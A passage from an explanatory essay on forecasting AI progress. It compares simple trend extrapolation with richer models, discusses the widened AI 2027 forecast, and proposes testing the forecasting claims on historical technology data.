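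Real organisational information could make up for this. By the same arithmetic, the eight-parameter model would break even if it explained about 29% of the variation that the simple line leaves unexplained. It would be easier to start with a single addition, such as the delay before release, which would have to explain only about 6%.

Forecasters can also allow for errors in their models by widening the range of their predictions. When the model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for an AI slightly stronger than an Automated Coder, Lifland put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't thought of. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth, although neither date has arrived.

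Marshall's main claim would take longest to test, because it concerned forecasts more than four or five years ahead. The fast trend in Epoch AI's index began only in 2024, so a five-year forecast made at the end of 2026 could not be scored until the end of 2031. Researchers could test the claim sooner on older industries, because Farmer and Lafond's data on 53 technologies cover decades and some of the companies that made those technologies have opened their archives to historians. They could check whether knowing how a chemical or chip manufacturer set its budgets would have produced better forecasts than the simple cost trend, though they would have to take the same care to exclude hindsight.
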